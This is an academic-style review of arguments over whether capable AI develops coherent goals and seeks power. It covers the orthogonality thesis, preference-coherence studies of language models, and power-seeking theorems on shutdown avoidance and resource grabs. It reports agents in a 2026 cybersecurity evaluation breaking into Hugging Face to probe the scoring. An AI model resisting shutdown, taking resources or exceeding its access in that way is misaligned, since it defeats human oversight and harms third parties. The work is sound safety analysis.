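Pressure for consistency would not be enough to give a system goals of its own. Grace says that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. She also expects an agent whose inconsistencies are repaired to resemble its earlier self, only less conflicted. For example, an assistant might tend to finish the user's job and also tend to stop when told, sometimes doing one and sometimes the other when the two conflict. A more consistent version might always stop, or might always carry on. Both would be consistent, so the result depends on which tendency was stronger and on who does the repairing.

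### Does finishing a long task require wanting something?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by considering what long tasks require. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he says an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This is a behaviourist definition, so it makes no claim about the AI's feelings or inner workings. We wouldn't ordinarily say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

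Long real-world tasks, such as big new engineering projects, run into surprises. A system that changed its target after each surprise would rarely finish. Soares concludes that getting better at long tasks and acting more as if one wants things are more or less the same change, and he calls the connection almost tautological.

He adds, with less argument, that the AI's goal might not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting things like good meals and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. He also warns that a system very good at overcoming obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

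If wanting an outcome just means reliably reaching it despite obstacles, any system that reliably finishes difficult tasks has wants by definition. That makes the main claim hard to deny, but it also limits what follows from it. A plumber fixing a leak despite a seized valve and a missing part has to keep to her goal all afternoon, but she stops if the customer cancels, and tomorrow she will work on somebody else's boiler. Her skill doesn't require a goal that outlasts the job or survives a cancellation. Soares's argument gives good reason to expect a system to persist during a task, but his warning about shutdown needs the further premise that the system will treat a cancellation as an obstacle rather than as the end of the job.

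A critical review posted under Soares's essay describes some ways that premise could fail. An AI might want to finish a long task but want even more to act with integrity, as people sometimes do. Developers could also keep people involved in the work and avoid building systems that pursue long tasks alone, although there are economic pressures against this.

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each carrying out a bounded task. For example, one service might propose railway routes, another might check them against the geology and a third might estimate their costs, while people choose among the results. Drexler argued that such services could together match the abilities of a superintelligent agent, including the ability to develop better AI, without forming a single agent with unified goals.

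The services and the people together steer towards a finished railway, so the whole arrangement wants one in Soares's sense, but the people supply the target and can withdraw it. A more serious problem for Drexler's picture is that passing work between services and waiting for human decisions takes time, so competition may favour giving the whole job to one agent.

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks almost certainly require them to recover from failed tests and misleading error messages, so the agents already want things in Soares's weak sense. Their success also shows that one general-purpose agent can do work that Drexler might have divided among several services. Yet people mostly use these agents as services. The same model can repair one user's database and write another user's game, taking its target from each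 request.

Some agents have gone well beyond what anyone asked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. This fits Soares's warning that a system may pursue something related to its assigned task but different from it. The incident is weaker evidence of lasting goals, because an interest in the scoring could arise from the evaluation and end with it. An agent that pursued the same unrequested outcome across unrelated jobs would be much stronger evidence.

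### Definitions of intelligence

On some definitions of intelligence, a link with goals is guaranteed. After collecting about 70 definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. To make this precise, they have the environment send the agent rewards that never add up to more than 1, and take the agent's goal to be to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum over every environment whose rules a computer could calculate:

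Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a three-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a five-bit program has a weight of 1/32. If an agent can expect a reward of 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second, the two environments add 0.1 and 0.0125 to its score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the measure is only a theoretical definition and can't be used to evaluate real agents directly.

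Under this definition, every highly intelligent agent is good at getting reward, because that is what the score measures. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without any objective, but they set this case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, however, the goal comes from the environment, and the agent need not contain one. In one example, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up on two coins. If the coins are fair, a device that always answers "one" does as well as any player can, and nobody would say it has a goal of its own. It would do badly in most other environments, where an agent must learn and adapt. But Legg and Hutter deliberately leave open how an agent works inside, so even a very high score wouldn't show what goals it has.

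Other definitions don't mention reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes Wang's definition of intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. This definition is less directly linked to goals, although we might still ask what counts as adapting well.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A route planner has a little of this skill, but its user chooses the destination. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine might have counting the grains of sand on an island as its only final goal. Bostrom allows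 for some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

This narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend. Even if there are moral truths that would motivate any fully rational agent, a machine might plan very well but lack the faculty needed to grasp them, and Bostrom would still call it intelligent. But the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. It doesn't establish which goals are likely, or that an intelligent system must have any. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one, which leads them to exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

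### Can a machine question its own goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first premise is true of general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, but the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If they are right, the two premises don't combine into a valid argument.

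Müller and Cannon think that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. A machine with only instrumental intelligence would stay within the problem it was solving, like a chess program limited to the board. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the standard story, it can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. If the program can think beyond the game to its off switch, they see no reason why it couldn't also question its goal.

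Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine could question its goal and still keep it. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips that would result, so switching will usually look like a mistake. It would switch in some cases, such as if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy it and every paperclip in reach, but offered to maintain 10^17 paperclips if it switched. Even then, it would be reasoning about means to an end, so Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

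This is a good answer to the charge that the argument needs two senses of the word. A machine that can think about ethics won't necessarily be moved by it, and Müller and Cannon don't show that every sufficiently intelligent machine would be. But the reply assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why the machine couldn't recognise that another goal was worthier and adopt it. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been simply to make paperclips, but he later conceded that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it". Such fixed goals may be impossible if there are moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, though Häggström doubts that there are.

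A capable machine might also have no fixed final goal, only a loose set of tendencies and whatever target its user gives it. Häggström's argument doesn't show that such a machine would be impossible or less capable. It might still be unsafe. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that powerful instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly.

### Measuring capability by finished tasks

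Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by measuring capability through the tasks a system completes. Such a measure doesn't require the system to have goals of its own, so an experiment could refute the claim that long tasks need them.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* presents preliminary results from 2025 on what predicts success at long tasks. Its hypothesis is that abilities such as persistence and adaptability underlie reliable independent work. Scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with performance on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8.

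Soares would expect results like these. But more advanced models tend to do better on many tests at once, so the correlations don't show that adaptability makes long tasks possible. A better test would compare models that are equally good at short tasks but differ in how well they adapt. Even if adaptability proved essential, a system could use it to pursue whatever target its user supplies.

Task scores can also hide whether an agent follows instructions. If a benchmark checks only whether the finished program works, an agent can get full marks after ignoring an instruction. Researchers could learn more by cancelling a day-long job halfway through, or replacing it with an incompatible one, and seeing whether the agent still pursues the original result. An agent that reliably finished long jobs when left alone and dropped them when told to would be strong evidence against the claim that such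 work requires goals of one's own. If the agent kept returning to the cancelled job, that would be a serious warning about that agent, but another equally capable agent might still stop when told to.

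## Do language models become more coherent as they become more capable?

Bales and Grace both expect some pressure towards consistency as AI systems become more competent. Researchers can look for its effects in language models by asking models of different ability to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then checking whether each model's choices are consistent with one another.

The best-known study of this kind, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), found a clear trend toward more decisive and more consistent choices in more capable models. It concluded that value systems had already emerged in them. Here, saying that a model "prefers" something means only that it tends to choose it.

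### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, asked each model which outcome it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times with the outcomes in each order. If a model picked the kayak in 14 of 20 answers, they assigned a probability of 0.7 to its preferring the kayak.

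There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in utility or that they had rarely compared. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average each time someone asks about it. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

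Here μ and σ² are the average and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. If x and y have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to the observed choices, then tested the predictions on pairs they had held back. Accurate predictions suggest that most of the choices reflect a single ranking.

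They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Higher-scoring models chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Their preferences were also less often circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a model tossed a coin for every pair.

The trend extended beyond simple choices to gambles, which more capable models valued closer to the expected utility of their prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

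Answers to such questions might depend on trivial details of wording. To check, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed them inside long software logs. The utilities of the two models they tested this way, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, hardly changed.

### What a forced choice can hide

Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but the completeness axiom allows indifference and rules out only preferential gaps. A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report indifference or a gap, so none of its answers could count against completeness.

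One of their examples shows the difficulty. GPT-4o answered "A" when offered $3,000 or a car, and answered "A" again when they swapped the options. It chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and show that the fitted utilities predict other choices better if such answers count as a 50–50 split.

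That is a good reason not to treat every order effect as confusion. But a preferential gap between the car and $3,000 would produce the same answers. Offering $3,100 instead would help to distinguish a gap from indifference, since an indifferent agent should then take the money.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing one. Depending on the model, between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the answers were neutral. These figures don't measure preferential gaps, because "depends" may be a sensible reply to a vague question about privacy and truthfulness. But they show that forcing a model to choose can produce a ranking from answers it would not otherwise give.

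The answer format also affected whether more capable models were more consistent. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the values with its choices in detailed moral dilemmas. When models had to choose in both tests, agreement between the two did not rise with capability. It rose when models could give neutral answers about the abstract values only, but not when they could give neutral answers in both tests.

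However, adding a "can't decide" option may not be enough to reveal gaps. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models read a list of someone's preferences and then said which of two bundles that person would prefer. In one version of the test, the two models got every comparison right when the list settled the answer, but almost never answered "can't decide" when it didn't. The test concerned someone else's preferences, but it shows that a model can give a definite answer without a definite ranking behind it.

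### Newer models and harder tests

The basic trend has held up in newer models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. Each model chose between tasks, such as two Quora questions or two pieces of professional work, and then had to carry out the one it chose. More capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles.

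Several of the models tended to pick an option because of its position. Wang and colleagues randomised the order, so a model that always picked the first option would have produced cycles by chance. If weaker models choose by position more often, the fall in cycles partly reflects a decline in this bias rather than the growth of a value system. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports a bias towards the first option in all but one of the open-weight models it covers, alongside high transitivity scores, from 0.957 to 1.

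A harder test is whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. Discarding unclear cases left 100 seven-step "ladders". They had models compare each step with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed this test.

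| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning through a problem before answering helped every model, but the largest model did worse than Mini with or without it. This seriously challenges the idea that coherence simply comes with scale, though three models from one family can't establish a general pattern. The test is also strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Models could therefore score low on it and still show very few cycles among randomly chosen outcomes, many of which are probably far apart in value and easy to rank.

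The remaining inconsistencies may have a structure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether seven open-weight models behaved as though each had one ranking plus random noise. If a model has one ranking and the noise is of the same kind for every option, a model that picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. All seven models broke this rule more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order were fixed.

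That result alone doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model, which allows more noise for some outcomes than for others. But their model can't produce a true cycle of preferences, and Chawla and colleagues found apparent cycles. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one language model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

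Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one or another each time it answers. Its overall preferences can then be circular, just as majority votes can make the company board's preferences circular. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was about 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B but only 1 for Gemma 4 31B. For Gemma 4 31B's preferences among jokes, the number was about 3. All seven models were fairly small, with between 7 and 35 billion weights, so larger ones might show less of this mixing.

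### Do models act on these preferences?

A model could rank outcomes consistently without the ranking affecting anything else it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the utility-fitting procedure on seven recent models. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-back choices, so the models' answers were highly consistent.

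The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They promised each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the promise compared the entries. Those written for a favoured outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit.

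The judges could detect differences in effort, since quality clearly improved in 25 of the 28 combinations when the prompt simply urged the model to do well. Entries also tended to be worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the models didn't ignore consequences altogether. A model might do its best work whatever the prize and still act on its preferences when choosing what to do. But the result makes it risky to infer what motivates a model from how it ranks outcomes.

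A model's preferences can also differ between questionnaires and games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to one-off preference questions with their play in strategic games. The answers implied more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment than the play did.

### Systematic and random mistakes

Another way to study consistency is to look at how models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether a model's mistakes all lean the same way or scatter at random. A clock that is always ten minutes fast makes a systematic error, whereas one that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow makes random errors. The researchers generally gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

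error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. This held even among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones but their answers varied more.

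The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks made smaller errors, but bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

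Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that their measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. Suppose a model's squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 3. The model becomes more accurate and less erratic, but its error-incoherence rises from 20 to 75 per cent. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted that the term had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications.

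The finding about long reasoning is stronger than the one about size, but its cause is uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one. The extra scatter might then come from the questions rather than from the model's reasoning going wrong. Letting models reason more slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4, which fits Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps. Averaging several answers also reduced the scatter, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

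These results don't contradict *Utility Engineering*. Hägele and colleagues measured errors against a known right answer, whereas Mazeika and colleagues asked for preferences, which have no right answer. Someone can have a consistent goal and still make random errors, as when a chess player who wants to win every game blunders. Errors can also be consistent without serving any goal, as when a student always gives the same wrong date for a battle.

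### Capability or training?

The tests support the modest claim that more capable language models tend to give more consistent answers when choosing between outcomes. It is less clear that greater capability causes this consistency.

Models learn from text written by people, most of whom would rather save a child than receive a kayak. A model that predicts this text more accurately will reproduce that preference more reliably. Similarly, a model that learns the populations of fifty cities will stop contradicting itself about which are larger, because the true populations have a consistent order. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that more capable models have similar utilities because their training data overlaps.

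Two of their other results fit this explanation. When they had a model answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. So one model can produce very different rankings depending on whom the prompt tells it to imitate. They also found that larger models come closer to a human pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Someone with this pattern might take $1,000 today over $1,100 next month, yet prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, and then change her mind when the year is up. The study didn't test for such reversals, but imitating people should make models more likely to show this pattern, which pressure for coherence should make rarer.

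After this first stage, developers also train models on questions and answers, which can make the models' choices more uniform. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models to copy larger ones may help explain why GPT-5.4 Mini did so well.

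Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain some preferences, such as the models' dislike of tedious tasks, which developers often reward them for doing. But people often write about how much they dislike tedium, so the models could still have picked up this preference from their training text. Researchers could test whether capability or training text explains coherence by training equally capable models, some on text that expresses consistent preferences and others on text that expresses circular ones. If both groups became consistent, capability would be the better explanation.

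Even then, the trend would not show that every capable model must be coherent, and it already has exceptions. GPT-5.4 was the highest-scoring model in Wang and colleagues' study, yet with reasoning off it failed more than half of Ajayi and colleagues' comparisons. Someone could reply that GPT-5.4 isn't capable enough for the claim to apply, but they would have to say in advance what level of capability is enough.

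## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

We normally need to know what an expected utility maximiser values to predict what it will do. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for almost any goal. If so, perhaps we can predict that an agent will pursue them without knowing its goal.

Omohundro gave the early version of the argument. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stay in operation, because there will probably be fewer paperclips if someone destroys it. It also has reasons to keep its present goal, improve itself and collect resources. Bostrom's later list is similar but adds better technology. Tarsney suggests that most of the items on such lists are forms of power, since survival, resources and information all let a machine do more.

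Bostrom inferred from the usefulness of these means that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad treats this as a separate claim, and catastrophic pursuit, meaning the pursuit of power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as a stronger one still. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also rejects the step from usefulness to pursuit, because pursuing something has drawbacks of its own. We can't assume these would be small for a superintelligence, because what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants, and the thesis is supposed to work without our knowing that.

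### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues proved the best-known theorem on the subject using a Markov decision process, a standard model of reinforcement learning. In this model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of possible next states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, which the agent collects for every step it spends there. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts nine tenths as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy collects the largest possible discounted total.

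In this model, an agent has power to the extent that it can achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, we draw a reward function at random, work out how much the best policy could collect from s, and average over many such draws:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

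Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets that state's reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, whose reward is 2/3 on average, so it has more power than the agent that is shut down.

How much power a state has depends on which reward functions we include in the average. If the only one we include rewards shutdown and nothing else, shutdown has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for a comparison that doesn't rely on picking the right reward functions.

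### Swapping the rewards

The theorems rely on permuting rewards, which means keeping the same numbers but changing which state gets which. Suppose an agent has to settle permanently in one of three states: shutdown, a library or a garden. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order, so there are six ways to assign them. An optimal agent chooses the state with reward 3. That state is shutdown in two of the six permutations, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four.

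The general proof works by swapping rewards. Exchanging the rewards of shutdown and the library turns any assignment in which shutdown is best into one in which the library is best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so those that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour something else. In this example, there are also two assignments in which the garden is best, so most assignments favour something other than shutdown.

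"Most" here means that at least as many permutations of a list of rewards favour one option as favour the other. The result is strong because it holds for every list of rewards, and for every probability distribution over reward functions if we permute the distribution in the same way.

One version of the theorem applies at every discount rate, but it requires that one action's options contain an exact copy of another's, which is rare. A second version applies much more widely, but only to agents that care about their average reward over the very long run. Such agents tend not to settle in any particular state when they could settle in others. They may still pass through an ordinary state, such as a spot in the middle of a room, but they can't leave shutdown once they enter it, so they tend to avoid it altogether.

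Suppose, for example, that a ghost is just to the player's left in Pac-Man. Going left leads straight to a single "game over" state, while going elsewhere keeps thousands of other long-run patterns within reach. So most ways of assigning rewards make it best to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the result for environments with many such symmetries. In one of the original examples, it raises the guaranteed share of permutations that avoid shutdown from a half to three quarters. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

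An action can lead to more power and still be the wrong choice for most reward functions. The theorem is therefore not circular, even though power is just the ability to get reward and optimal agents get as much reward as they can. Turner and colleagues show this with a counterexample that works roughly like a building with three rooms. A corridor leads to all three, and a side door leads more quickly to two of them. The corridor gives an agent more power, because the best of three random rewards is 3/4 on average and the best of two is only 2/3. But two thirds of the time, the best room is one of the two behind the side door, and an optimal agent then takes the door.

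The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues caution that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that their count weights every permutation equally, although designers try to choose good reward functions and may make some permutations much more likely than others.

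### Dreamland

The count also depends on how finely we divide the world into states. Thorstad exploits this by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave.

Suppose we split shutdown into five such states and keep the library and the garden. Five of the seven states are now in Dreamland, so for any list of seven different rewards, the highest one falls in Dreamland in five sevenths of the permutations. The reasoning that seemed to show that agents avoid shutdown now shows that they prefer harmless inactivity.

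Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with a dilemma. If they accept that agents would enter Dreamland, developers could remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, they are probably right, but their argument then depends on a view about what agents care about and no longer on the number of states.

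The theorem applies to the seven states just as well as to the three, so Dreamland doesn't refute it. It shows that the count shouldn't be treated as the probability that a real agent will resist shutdown, because 4 out of 6 and 5 out of 7 are both correct counts for the same machine, described in two ways.

One possible repair is to count goals differently. *Instrumental convergence* examines which strategies are best for most goals with short descriptions. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is short, but a goal that ranks five kinds of sheep-counting against a library and a garden takes longer to state. Under this count, dividing shutdown more finely would make less difference. However, this assumes that agents are likely to have simple goals, which needs its own evidence.

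It is better to compare the options directly than to count them. An agent that stays on can sit idle, with the same effect on the outside world as being off, or it can do other things. So whatever its goals for the outside world, staying on is at least as good as shutting down, however many states we divide shutdown into. Tarsney argues for the value of survival in this way, though he grants that the argument requires some idealisation.

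The argument works best for an idealised agent that cares only about results in the outside world and can stay on without drawbacks. An agent that cares about obeying its operators would prefer switching off to refusing and then sitting idle. Staying on may also have drawbacks if people are trying to prevent it.

Even a perfect argument that agents avoid shutdown wouldn't show that they would try to disempower humanity, a gap Thorstad calls premise shifting. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it was trying. Power in the theorem's sense doesn't fill the gap either, because it is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and those might be to help people, drink green tea or save the whales. Thorstad also doubts that a carefully trained agent could easily have ended up with a permuted version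 of its values, but that doubt is about training, not the theorem.

### Taking resources from a region

We can learn more about resources from an older model, which doesn't count goals. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions. An agent can act in each region separately, and it adds up how much it values the final state of each one. They ask what the agent will do with a region it doesn't care about, which might be where people live.

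Whether an optimal agent leaves the region alone depends on whether the region offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses and yields some extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. Suppose the agent doesn't care about the region. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without any help from the region, then every optimal strategy takes something from the region. The same is true if the agent cares about the region a little. For example, if spoiling the region would lose the agent at most 5 units of value and the resources would gain it 8 units elsewhere, leaving the region alone can't be optimal.

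Dreamland does not undermine this result, but the result assumes that the agent cares little about the region. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the result but finds it unsurprising, noting that he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. We want to know whether AI systems would care as little about people. In the model, someone simply chooses how much weight each region gets, and Thorstad sees no reason why designers wouldn't give the human region a large weight.

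Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example suggesting that a large weight isn't enough. In their "Bit Universe", each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can ruin a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about a region, it ruins nearly every digit there, and if it cares a great deal, it fills the region with 1s. Either way, the inhabitants are unlikely to get the arrangement they wanted, because that would require the agent to care about the region in the way they do. This is a fair warning to designers, but Thorstad points out that the theorems don't show that an AI's values would be so unlike ours.

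### What random desires would favour

Gallow tests the thesis by granting much of what its defenders assume. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent who chooses rationally and whose desires we should treat as random. That means we expect every possible world to satisfy her equally well, we think she is equally likely to like a world more or less than we expected, and we can't infer from how much she likes one world how much she likes any other.

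If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are, even if they are switching herself off and staying on. Gallow finds only three ways her choices would be predictably biased.

When she has three or more options, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose our uncertainty about how much she likes each world follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The value of an act that leads to one world for certain has the same standard deviation. The value of an act with an even chance of leading to either of two worlds is the average of their values, and its standard deviation is only about 0.71. An option whose value is more spread out is more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst.

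She also tends to choose acts that leave her more options later. Suppose somebody offers her ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She should take the first prize only if she likes it more than the other nine. If we are equally uncertain about how much she wants each prize, she will wait nine times out of ten.

Finally, in many simple situations she leans towards keeping her present desires, because a future self with different desires might choose something she doesn't now want. Gallow thinks this is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the stronger claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

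Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. A preference for having further choices can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible plans than stopping, so random desires make her more likely to play.

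Gallow's result about pairs of acts is less damaging to the thesis than it may sound. Suppose Sia has a hundred plans. One leaves her as she is, and the other 99 all begin with building a powerful tool and then use it in different ways. If she is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, and equally likely to have any of the hundred as her favourite, then there is a 99 per cent chance that her favourite begins with building the tool. Defenders of instrumental convergence have this sort of case in mind, and it fits Gallow's own finding about keeping choices open. Replying to a similar objection, Gallow said he was confident of what he had proved, but not of what random desires would favour in such a decision.

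Whether a real grab for power resembles the powerful tool depends on the situation. Getting rid of people might remove a threat to Sia, but it might also leave her with fewer decisions to make, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. Even a real bias toward an outcome may not make it likely. Gallow says that people picking a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either.

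He finds so little convergence partly because he allows Sia to have desires about everything, including what she does along the way. If she loves calculating the digits of pi, she may not want to stop to conquer the world. She might also prefer being off to being on and idle, or the reverse. In that case, the argument that staying on includes everything shutdown offers doesn't apply to her.

### Can we rank an agent's options by power?

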